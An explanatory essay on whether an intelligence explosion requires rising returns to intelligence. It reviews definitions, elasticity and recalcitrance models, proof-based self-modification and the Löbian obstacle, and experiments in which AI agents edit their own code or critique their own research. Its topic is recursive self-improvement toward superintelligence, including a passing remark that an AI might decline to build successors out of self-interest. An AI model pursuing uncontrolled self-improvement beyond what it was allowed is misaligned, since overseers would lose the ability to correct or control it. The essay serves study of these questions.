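# Does an intelligence explosion need a sustained rise in returns to intelligence?

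## What do "intelligence explosion" and "returns to intelligence" mean?

An intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. The idea is about sixty years old and was speculation for most of that time, but AI companies now report that their systems speed up their research, and economists have started to model the process with the tools they use for economic growth. According to a common argument, an explosion needs AI systems that can find their own faults and design repairs, and each gain in intelligence must bring a benefit large enough to drive the next gain. People often shorten that last requirement to "rising returns to intelligence". Whether it is a requirement depends on the meanings of "explosion" and "returns", and writers on the subject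 use both words in several ways.

### Good's inference

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once people could use a machine to design a better one. The widely quoted passage is from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where Good (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine "could design even better machines". Good concludes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

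A machine that is better at every intellectual activity is, by definition, better at designing machines. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good leaves the next step implicit, in which the first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. But repetition alone isn't enough for an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers gives a counterexample in *The Singularity* (2010), in which a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, with the gains continuing to halve. Every machine in that series is more intelligent than its designer, but none is more than about 21% above the starting point.

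So "unquestionably" depends on an unstated assumption about how much each gain in intelligence helps produce further gains. Chalmers's version of this assumption, the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks whether a system can get sustained returns when it reinvests cognitive improvements in further improving cognition. Neither Chalmers nor Yudkowsky requires these returns to rise.

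The loop itself is usually called recursive self-improvement, a term that is also used loosely. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky with a fairly demanding sense, in which a system expands its capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that some people apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which covers nearly everything humans have ever invented, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Ord's usage is broad. He includes cases where humans still do almost all the work, where an AI system builds an entirely new one instead of altering itself, and where the gains quickly fade. The broad sense seems better here, because a narrower one would assume part of the answer. Recursive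 self-improvement then means that AI systems contribute to the design of better AI systems, whether or not this leads to an explosion.

### Three strengths of "explosion"

In the weakest sense of "intelligence explosion", AI ends up far beyond human level, at whatever pace. Chalmers argues for roughly this. His endpoint is a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and he allows each step beyond human-level AI to take decades. Others include speed in the definition. Yudkowsky's thesis is that an AI could grow in capability on a timescale that seems fast relative to human experience, and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes progress so quick that years of advances happen within months. Even progress this fast need not keep accelerating. Ord imagines AI making research ten times faster, so that progress follows the same curve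 as before but each year brings a decade's worth of human-only progress. He still expects many of the dangers of an explosion in this case.

A self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger claim, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising even though outside inputs (human researchers and computing hardware) stay fixed. If inputs were not fixed, AI progress could speed up just because companies buy more chips each year, which would be little evidence that better AI is driving better AI. Tadepalli (2026) uses this meaning in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which defines a "software intelligence explosion" as a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress with computing power and human labour held constant.

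The strongest meaning of "intelligence explosion" is a finite-time singularity, in which a quantity passes every finite level before some fixed date. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for this and use "self-sustaining acceleration" as a separate term. Such a singularity is a feature of a model. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* opens with an example from 1960, when von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two millennia of world population and found that it went to infinity on 13 November 2026. Ord says he isn't sure that anyone in the field believes AI capability will literally become infinite. Researchers who use such models typically expect them to fit well for some interesting period and then fail before the date arrives.

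Growth can keep accelerating forever without reaching a singularity. In Ord's example, a measure of intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. After ten months it is about 67 times its starting level, and its growth rate keeps rising, but the level is still finite on every future date. If the feedback loop alone produced this pattern, Cunningham and colleagues would classify it as a self-sustaining acceleration but not as an explosion.

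Ord's example would also fail Tadepalli's formal definition. Tadepalli's verbal description mentions only acceleration, but his equation requires the growth rate to keep rising at a sustained *proportional* rate as the technology level rises. In Ord's example, each increase in the growth rate requires multiplying the level by a larger factor than the last, so the proportional response falls towards zero. Tadepalli remarks that a finite-time singularity would have been another reasonable definition and that the two coincide in his model. Researchers using different definitions could therefore agree on all the numbers in a forecast but disagree about whether it contains an intelligence explosion.

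The wiki on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, describes an intelligence explosion as what happens when a machine intelligence gets "fast, consistent returns" on work that it invests in its own cognitive powers over an extended period. This wording makes consistent returns necessary by definition. That's fine as a description, but it isn't evidence that an explosion needs them.

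### Four readings of "rising returns"

Whether an intelligence explosion needs a sustained rise in returns depends on what the returns are measured against. For example, a hypothetical laboratory has AI systems do all its research on a fixed stock of chips. Its technology level is its algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when it needs less computation to reach a given level of AI performance. When efficiency quadruples, the same chips run four times as many AI researchers. A researcher-month is the work one AI researcher does in a month, and for simplicity, no researcher duplicates another's work.

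| Algorithmic efficiency | Gain per researcher-month | The same gain in per cent | AI researchers on the chips | Total gain per month | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 point | 1% | 10 | 10 points | 10% |
| 400 | 2 points | 0.5% | 40 | 80 points | 20% |
| 1,600 | 4 points | 0.25% | 160 | 640 points | 40% |

Returns in this laboratory are rising if "returns" means the absolute gain per unit of research effort, since a researcher-month adds 1 point at first, later 2, and later 4. But the proportional improvement in the algorithms per researcher-month has fallen from 1% to 0.25%, which is what people usually mean when they say ideas are getting harder to find. The growth rate keeps doubling anyway, because the workforce grows faster than this proportional gain shrinks.

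A third reading measures the whole loop with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. If the laboratory's efficiency rises from 100 to 101, its total monthly gain rises from 10 points to about 10.15. A 1% higher technology level has made improvement 1.5% faster, so the elasticity is 1.5. This is a *total* elasticity because it counts every route by which better technology feeds back into the speed of improvement. Here, better algorithms make each researcher-month yield more points (an elasticity of 0.5) and let the same chips run more researchers (an elasticity of 1). Cunningham and colleagues' general rule is to multiply the elasticities along each route and then add the results.

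An elasticity of 1 is the threshold for accelerating growth. Monthly growth is the monthly gain divided by the level, so it rises only if the gain rises by a larger percentage than the level does. With an elasticity of 1.5, the move from 100 to 101 raises monthly growth from 10% to about 10.05%. With an elasticity of 0.5, monthly growth would fall to about 9.95% and gradually keep falling. At exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, which is ordinary exponential growth.

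On the remaining and most demanding reading, the total elasticity itself keeps growing, say from 1.5 to 1.7 to 2. The invented laboratory doesn't meet this condition, because its elasticity is 1.5 in every row of the table. Real elasticities may well change. Cunningham and colleagues stress that they need not be constant, and that acceleration at one moment doesn't guarantee acceleration forever, so a growth spurt is possible. The phrase "a sustained rise in returns" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that the elasticity stays above 1 or that it keeps rising, which are very different conditions.

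Two related measures also use 1 as their threshold, but only Tadepalli's threshold matches that of elasticity. Tadepalli defines returns as the number of times the thing being improved doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In his model, these returns exceed 1 exactly when the total elasticity, in the long run, exceeds 1. Yudkowsky introduces his multiplication factor *k* with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, where *k* was the average number of new neutrons that resulted from one neutron. There *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. (He offers the reactor as a simple starting case and says he is not arguing by analogy.) A steady *k* above 1 produces exponential growth, since twice as many neutrons make new ones twice as fast, and this corresponds to an elasticity of exactly 1. So someone who says that "returns above one"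 are enough for an explosion may be claiming steady exponential growth or runaway acceleration, depending on which measure they mean.

Which reading applies can also depend on the scale of measurement. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two strengths gives the odds of winning, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by strength. Chalmers similarly concedes that if his own argument succeeds for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. A finite-time singularity depends less on the scale, because if a quantity passes every finite level before some date, so does its logarithm. Ord finds that the answer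 to whether a singularity occurs is therefore the same for any two measures where unbounded growth in either implies unbounded growth in the other. Claims about rising returns mean little without a stated scale, and algorithmic efficiency at least has a natural one, because it is measured in computation.

All of these readings concern how much intelligence helps in designing AI, which is a different quantity from how much it helps in the outside world, such as in medicine, business or war. Chalmers separates a self-amplifying capacity, such as programming ability, from the capacities we care about, which explode only to the extent that they correlate with it. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish "narrow" capabilities that help with AI research from "broad" ones that are economically valuable. An AI could become extremely good at making training runs cheaper while becoming barely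 more useful to a hospital. AI could also bring large benefits outside the laboratory with hardly any feedback into AI design.

### Necessary, sufficient, or neither

A condition is necessary for a result if the result can't happen without it. Oxygen is necessary for a log fire, but it isn't sufficient, since a log can lie in the open air for years without burning. A condition is sufficient if it guarantees the result, as heavy rain guarantees a wet lawn when nothing covers the grass. Rain isn't necessary, though, because a sprinkler can also wet the grass. Some conditions are both necessary and sufficient. Tadepalli proves that in his model a software intelligence explosion occurs if and only if two separate returns, one to efficiency and one to capability, both exceed 1. Each of the two is necessary, but neither is sufficient alone. The proof applies to real AI research only as far as the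 model's assumptions do.

Three strengths of explosion and four readings of rising returns make twelve pairs. When outside inputs are fixed, a total elasticity that stays above 1 is equivalent to a growth rate that keeps rising as technology advances. Rising returns in that sense are therefore both necessary and sufficient for a self-sustaining acceleration, which settles one pair. For each of the other eleven, it is still open whether a sustained rise in returns is necessary for an explosion and whether it is sufficient.

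## Which conditions does the argument for an explosion assume?

The usual argument for an intelligence explosion has three steps. First, an AI system finds faults in its own design, meaning anything that makes it worse than it could be, such as a wasteful training method. Second, it designs repairs and either alters itself or builds a successor that includes them. Third, the new system is improved enough that another round of finding and repairing faults also brings a worthwhile gain, so the cycle repeats.

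Writers seldom list all three links together. The closest match is probably an old wiki entry, LessWrong's *Intelligence explosion*. It describes an intelligent agent that analyses the processes that produce its intelligence, improves on them, and creates a successor that does the same. Each agent surpasses its predecessor and is "thus more able" to improve the next one, until the process reaches some limit. The entry describes fault-finding and repair explicitly, but supports the payoff only with the word "thus". A successor could be slightly more able to improve the next one and still achieve less, because the easy repairs have already been made.

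Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, compress the argument further, into the single claim that if people create human-level AI, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. (The current LessWrong entry summarises their chapter as finding this almost certain, which is stronger than their own abstract.) A reader who doubts the claim can't tell from its wording which link in the chain to question.

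The links also differ in kind. Fault-finding and repair are abilities that a system either has or lacks for a given type of fault, so one good example is enough to show that it has them. The payoff is a rate, so researchers need at least two rounds of repair to measure it and many more to know whether it lasts. A system that repairs itself and becomes 10% better has shown both abilities, but nobody can tell from that one repair whether the next will bring a gain of 12% or 1%.

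A system can lose abilities as it improves itself. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, suggests that a system's complexity might grow faster than its ability to understand itself, so that it starts out capable of complete self-analysis but later loses that ability. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. The abilities therefore have to last through every round, though the chain can fail even if they do.

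### When every repair works and progress still stalls

For example, intelligence levels off about 21% above its start in Chalmers's series of shrinking gains. Suppose that an AI system finds and repairs a fault in every cycle, but that each gain is half the one before, starting at 10%. From a starting level of 100, intelligence rises to 110, then 115.5, then about 118.4. After ten cycles it is about 121.3, and no number of further cycles will take it past 121.4, because the gains add up to at most 20% and compounding adds only a little more. Finding and repairing a fault in every cycle is therefore not enough even for a large rise, which is the weakest sense of "explosion".

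Halving is a steep decline, though, and the ceiling depends heavily on the rate of decline. The outcomes below all assume a first gain of 10%.

| Each gain compared with the one before | First three gains | Level that the system approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 10%, 5%, 2.5% | 1.21 times the start |
| One tenth smaller | 10%, 9%, 8.1% | 2.65 times the start |
| One hundredth smaller | 10%, 9.9%, 9.8% | about 17,300 times the start |
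| The same size | 10%, 10%, 10% | no ceiling |

In the third row, returns diminish in every cycle, yet the system still ends up thousands of times above its starting level. It passes 100 times that level after 65 cycles, compared with 49 for a system whose gains stay at 10%. Diminishing returns can therefore lead to either a fizzle or an enormous rise, so anyone who argues that returns will diminish needs to specify how quickly.

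### Extendible methods and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers gives the most careful version of the argument, with separate premises for each stage. He writes AI for human-level systems, AI+ for systems more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for superintelligence. The step from AI to AI+ relies on an *extendible method*, meaning one that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at reproducing doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation (a detailed computer simulation of a brain) isn't obviously extendible either, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training.

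The step from AI+ to AI++ relies instead on the proportionality thesis. In Chalmers's formal version, if one system has twice as much of some capacity as another, it can design systems with at least twice as much of that capacity as those the other can design. So if people can build a system 10% better than themselves, that system can build one at least 10% better than itself, and so on. This step requires the payoff only to hold steady. At 10% per generation, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase.

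The thesis can also naturally be read as a claim about an elasticity of at least 1, meaning that a designer with 1% more intelligence can produce a design at least 1% more intelligent. In the halving series, the design improves by only about 0.5%. This elasticity compares one generation with the next and ignores how long a generation takes, so it differs from the total elasticity, which concerns the speed of improvement.

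The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the one before, must reach a limit. Chalmers replies that his definitions rule out such a series, because each generation has to exceed the last by at least a fixed step, δ. This answers the objection logically, but the argument still depends on the premise that every generation will in fact achieve δ, which in turn depends on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers accepts this and calls the thesis "the key issue". He admits that he has no knockdown argument for it, and regrets that none of the commentators in the symposium on his paper concentrated on it.

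Growth also depends on whether δ is a ratio or a fixed amount. If δ is a ratio, growth is exponential from one generation to the next, and at 10% per generation the system reaches 100 times its starting level in 49 generations. If δ is a fixed amount, say 10 points on a scale where the first system scores 100, the percentage gains shrink (10%, 9.1%, 8.3%) and reaching the same level takes 990 generations, though there is still no ceiling.

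Chalmers offers some support for the thesis. He thinks a 10% increase in the relevant capacities would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10% in the next generation. He compares Alan Turing with an average person, and suggests that a modest difference in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. This shows that a small advantage can have a large effect once, but it doesn't show that the effect repeats, because Turing's successors had to start after he had already made his discoveries.

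He also weakens the thesis he has to prove. It only needs to hold for some type of system that people can build and that can build more of its own type, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

A teacher in an audience at Berkeley suggested a parody that has exactly the same form as Good's argument and isolates its weak point. A superteacher would be one who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Teaching teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Skilled teachers do correct faults in their teaching and train other teachers, yet no teaching explosion has followed. Chalmers replies that people may not be able to train a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. AI design could well differ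 from teaching in both respects, but a defender of the explosion has to show that it does with more than Good's wording.

According to Chalmers, an explosion also requires systems to use their ability to design successors. War or an energy shortage could prevent this, humans could forbid it, or an AI might decide that creating a successor was against its interests. Chalmers thinks that if no explosion happens, the most likely reason is a lack of motivation or a deliberate decision to stop.

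### Optimization power, recalcitrance and reinvestment

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expresses the argument as an equation in which the rate at which a system's intelligence increases equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Skill at finding and repairing faults increases optimization power. The equation has no separate term for the payoff because the payoff depends on how both quantities change as the system becomes more intelligent.

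In a simple case, the AI does all the work of improving itself, and its optimization power is proportional to its intelligence. Whether an explosion occurs then depends on how recalcitrance changes each time intelligence doubles.

| Recalcitrance when intelligence doubles | Speed of improvement | Growth rate | Long-run course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 4 times as fast | Doubles | Finite-time singularity |
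| Stays the same | Twice as fast | Stays the same | Exponential growth |
| Doubles | Stays the same | Halves | Growth in a straight line |
| Quadruples | Half as fast | Falls to a quarter | Ever slower growth, but no ceiling |

The total elasticities in these rows are 2, 1, 0 and −1. Here the growth rate rises only if recalcitrance falls, but that follows from the assumption about optimization power. If a doubling of intelligence quadrupled optimization power, perhaps because better software also let more copies run on the same chips, the growth rate would rise even if improvement became harder, as long as recalcitrance rose by less than a factor of two.

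Optimization power, as Bostrom defines it, also includes human effort. A company can raise it by hiring twice as many engineers, without any contribution from its AI. Bostrom therefore defines a "crossover", the point beyond which most of the system's further improvement comes from its own work.

Yudkowsky treats the payoff, which he calls the return on cognitive reinvestment, as the central unknown. An AI can put its cognitive work into obtaining more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which give it more cognitive work to invest. He uses his multiplication factor *k* to sketch what would follow from low, medium and high returns.

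In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Yudkowsky's example is a world where an amount of work *w* returns only log(*w*), as might happen if each further step in performance took several times as much computation as the last. The AI reinvests that return and gets log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. With natural logarithms and 1,000 units of work, the first return is about 6.908 and the second about 6.915. The third exceeds the second by less than 0.00001. Such an AI could be excellent at finding and repairing its faults and still have almost nothing to gain from another round.

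In the "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, and AI would speed up growth gradually. The model for this is the world economy, which has grown only roughly exponentially for decades even though it is full of intelligent people who reinvest their discoveries. In the "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the returns also arrive quickly, because the AI can rewrite its own software or obtain more servers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

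Yudkowsky takes the point about speed from the Chicago reactor, whose neutron count doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. The rest, called prompt neutrons, had a multiplication factor *k* of only 0.9946 and could not have sustained the reaction on their own. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the reactor's actual *k*, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. The return per round and the time per round are separate quantities, and the three-link argument covers only the return.

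### How much does the system have to understand?

Loosemore and Goertzel (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, name only one absolute prerequisite, an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities) smart enough to understand its own design. Competence at household tasks would not be enough. On their account, the explosion begins when an AGI is qualified to work in a laboratory that builds AGIs. They therefore treat the abilities to find faults and to repair them as a single condition, self-understanding.

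In their article, Loosemore and Goertzel consider the returns to intelligence through a list of possible obstacles to an explosion. The futurist Anders Sandberg had asked which bottleneck would most limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself, and suggested candidates including investment, slow experiments, software complexity, hardware and bandwidth. Loosemore and Goertzel argue that none of these is likely to stop an AGI from reaching 100 to 1,000 times the human level, which is what they mean by an explosion. They would count even a climb that took a century as "an explosion of sorts".

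Their answer on software complexity is the most interesting for the three-link argument. If the AGI's software proved too complicated to improve, they say, it could instead develop hardware that ran the same software a thousand times faster. That would meet their definition of an explosion. But it would be a single large gain, which doesn't require each improvement to make the next one easier, and the AGI would have to understand chips more than its own thinking. So one big enough improvement might produce as large a rise as a long series would.

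Their answer on experiments is weaker. They observe that laboratories today are short of scientists, and argue that it would be a strange coincidence if science had also reached the limit of how fast experiments can run. But a laboratory that spends its money sensibly will buy better equipment when experiments hold it back and hire more people when it lacks scientists, until both constrain it to a similar degree. A shortage of scientists is therefore poor evidence that experiments could run much faster. Even if every obstacle on Sandberg's list were harmless, that would show only that none of them blocks the loop, and we still wouldn't know the size of each gain.

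Yudkowsky thinks an explosion could start with much less understanding. He writes that Good's ultraintelligent machine is a sufficient condition but "far more than necessary". Evolution produced human brains through mutation, recombination and selection, without foresight or any model of a brain. An AI might therefore start the loop by making cruder changes to its design than a human computer scientist would, but many more of them. His median estimate, which he presents as very uncertain, is that the starting point is well above an improved optimizing compiler (a program that rewrites other programs to run faster) and significantly below an AI version of the mathematician John von Neumann that works faster than the original and on many things at once.

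The same disagreement came up in the responses to Chalmers. The engineer Igor Aleksander argued that people would need complete knowledge of themselves to design something more intelligent than a human. Chalmers doubts this because artificial evolution and machine learning can reach intelligence without a full theory of the mind, by a route unlike the human one.

Yudkowsky and Chalmers have the better of this argument, I think it is fair to say, at least about what is necessary in principle.

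An AI that tries out many changes does not need to diagnose what is wrong, provided it can tell a better version from a worse one. That comparison is not trivial, and Yampolskiy asks how a system should compare two versions of itself when one is better at chess and the other at poker.

### Conditions that hold by definition

Some writers define recursive self-improvement in a way that requires lasting returns. Yampolskiy distinguishes software that modifies itself, software that improves itself, and software that improves itself recursively. The recursive kind must get "better at getting better". In theory, he says, a truly recursive system escapes diminishing returns, and its improvements become more substantial with time. Adding more memory of the same type wouldn't count, because the system would have to engineer a better type.

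Yampolskiy's example of a process that falls short is an optimizing compiler that a programmer runs on its own source code. The first run might make the compiler 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more runs the gain is zero. These illustrative figures follow the same pattern as the halving series. Under his definition, the compiler was never truly recursive, so it doesn't count as a case of recursive self-improvement that stalled. Rising returns are then necessary by definition, as being unmarried is for being a bachelor, and no experiment could show otherwise.

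The "consistent returns" in the current LessWrong definition work in the same way, but are a weaker condition than rising returns. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* puts a condition on growth instead. Under the hypothesis it examines, the general intelligence of artificial agents will undergo accelerated growth, and this will lead to a discontinuity in human history. If "accelerated" means that the growth rate rises, steady growth of 10% per generation would not meet the definition, even after it had produced a superintelligence.

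Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, define an intelligence explosion by its outcome, as a chain of events in which human-comparable AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. They ask separately which assumptions would make that plausible. Under this definition, the claim that an explosion needs rising returns could be false, so it has to be supported by showing that every route without rising returns would either fall short of that capability or take too long to reach it.

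That can't be shown in general for the height of the rise, since gains that stay at 10%, or that shrink by a hundredth each time, are enough to pass any plausible threshold for superintelligence. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* goes further and suggests that an artificial general intelligence might reach at least a mild form of superintelligence with no recursive self-improvement at all. The speed of such a rise also depends on how long each cycle takes, a generation time that Ord treats as a neglected parameter in its own right. Sixty-five cycles take about two months if each lasts a day, but most of a human lifetime if each lasts a year.

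## Can AI systems find their own faults and design repairs?

AI systems can already find some of their own faults and design some repairs. AI agents, language models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor, rewrite parts of their own software and retrain other models. How well they do seems to depend more on whether there is a quick, reliable way to test the result than on whether they are finding faults or repairing them.

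### Finding faults

Checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. A person can confirm in a minute that 89 times 97 is 8,633, but finding those two factors from 8,633 alone takes longer. A system can use this gap to improve on its own work. Suppose that each of its attempts at a problem has an independent 20% chance of being right. If it makes ten attempts and a perfect check picks out any correct one, it succeeds about 89% of the time, compared with 20% if it picks one of the ten at random.

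Programmers can often check code well by running it against a set of tests. There is no comparable test for whether an experiment is well designed or a research question is worth asking. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this matters for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Many of its tasks are fuzzy and hard to supervise, so automated research could look compelling but contain critical errors that both humans and AI agents miss, leaving people confident in a system that had failed.

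Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested research judgement directly. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a table of data has shifted away from what a model can handle. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers, on a scale from 1 to 6, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

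The agents got plenty of criticism from a separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper and a review form. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later, such as the use of hand-picked examples. So the agents could find faults in their own work, up to a point. But the AI reviewer mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright, and it listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones, which the agents then treated as equally important. We also can't tell whether the reviewer recognises quality, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

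The agents did worse at repair. They responded to serious criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agent working on shifted data tried six approaches, dropped all of them within fourteen hours, and never tried another, although it had more than four days left. It wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist.

Kirgis and colleagues also tried something closer to self-repair. They gave another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, the logs of their pilot runs and asked it to fix the scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single run, and none of them seemed to solve the underlying problems.

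Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But nearly every failure reappeared when they repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and they plan further tests with newer models. The agents did much better at engineering. They repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments almost unaided, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

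### Three kinds of repair

An AI system can edit the code around its model, such as its instructions, tools and working routine. This is quick and cheap but leaves the model itself unchanged. The system can also retrain a model, which changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Or it can build a successor, perhaps with a new architecture, which usually costs far more. Yampolskiy calls self-improvement "direct" if the system makes every modification itself and "indirect" if humans or other AI systems take part.

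All three kinds count as recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, but success at one is weak evidence of success at another. For example, an agent that writes itself a better file editor may still be unable to design a better training run.

### The Gödel machine

The strictest approach to self-repair is to require a proof before every change. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that does this. It starts with one routine for acting in the world and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its environment, and a utility function that measures its success.

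The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs. The machine makes a rewrite once the searcher has proved that doing so now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone would let the search continue, so the comparison includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. A rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite that passes this test is globally optimal, given the axioms and the available resources. The machine never has to diagnose a fault, because it only compares one version with another.

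But it has to ignore every improvement that it can't prove. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the usefulness of a rewrite may be one of them. In practice, useful facts about AI systems rarely have proofs. For example, a new testing tool might help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on how each agent's model was trained.

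### Trusting a successor

Relying on proof raises another difficulty when an agent wants to hand over to a successor. Suppose the agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and its successor will reason by the same rules. Before approving the successor, the agent wants to prove that whatever the successor proves will be true. It therefore needs to prove, for every statement X, "if X is provable, then X is true".

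Löb's theorem prevents a consistent agent from proving that everything it can prove is true. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states the theorem this way: if a system at least as powerful as standard arithmetic can prove "if X is provable, then X", it can prove X itself. An agent that could prove that conditional for every X could therefore prove anything, including that 0 equals 1, and its proofs would be worthless. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the problem exists even before the agent modifies itself, because it can't affirm the soundness of its present reasoning.

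According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that an agent of this kind can prove its successor's theory consistent only if that theory is weaker than its own. Each generation could then prove less than the one before, a problem for self-improvement that they called the Löbian obstacle.

Researchers have found several ways around this obstacle. One is to let the successor prove theorems but not act on them. *Paradoxes of rational agency* also describes two ways to construct an endless series of agents, each able to justify activating the next, without any falling below a chosen level of deductive power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics that avoid the obstacle altogether. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason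 with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties from one version to the next.

The obstacle matters less to the explosion argument than it might seem, because it limits only how certain an agent can be about its successor. A successor can be better without a proof that it is, and human engineers regularly release improved software without one.

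### Testing instead of proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the demand for proof and tested each change instead. Their system started with a single coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each cycle then went through four steps:

1. The system chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
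2. The parent examined logs of its own performance on a coding benchmark and proposed a new feature.
3. It added the feature to its own code, which produced a new agent.
4. The system tested the new agent and archived it if it could still edit code.

The system ran for 80 cycles on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in real Python projects, and 80 on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages.

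| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with the original model | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with OpenAI's o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The agents gave themselves a more precise file editor, learned to make several attempts at a problem, and used another model to pick the best attempt. These changes also helped with models and problems that were not used in the search, so the agents had done more than memorise one test.

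In one comparison run, the original agent made all the modifications, and progress soon tapered off. This suggests that the improved agents in the main experiment were better at making further improvements. In another, the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, and it made very little progress on SWE-bench because one bad change hampered everything after it. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored worse than their parents.

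The underlying model and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stayed fixed, so the experiment demonstrates code editing but not retraining. The starting agent was deliberately simple, which left easy gains to find, and each SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The agents diagnosed their own failures and wrote the changes, but neither comparison run left out the diagnosis step, so the experiment doesn't show how much diagnosis helped.

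Two related systems with fewer restrictions, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). Zhang and colleagues had assumed that agents that code better also improve themselves better. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine instead guides its search by measuring the productivity of whole lineages of agents.

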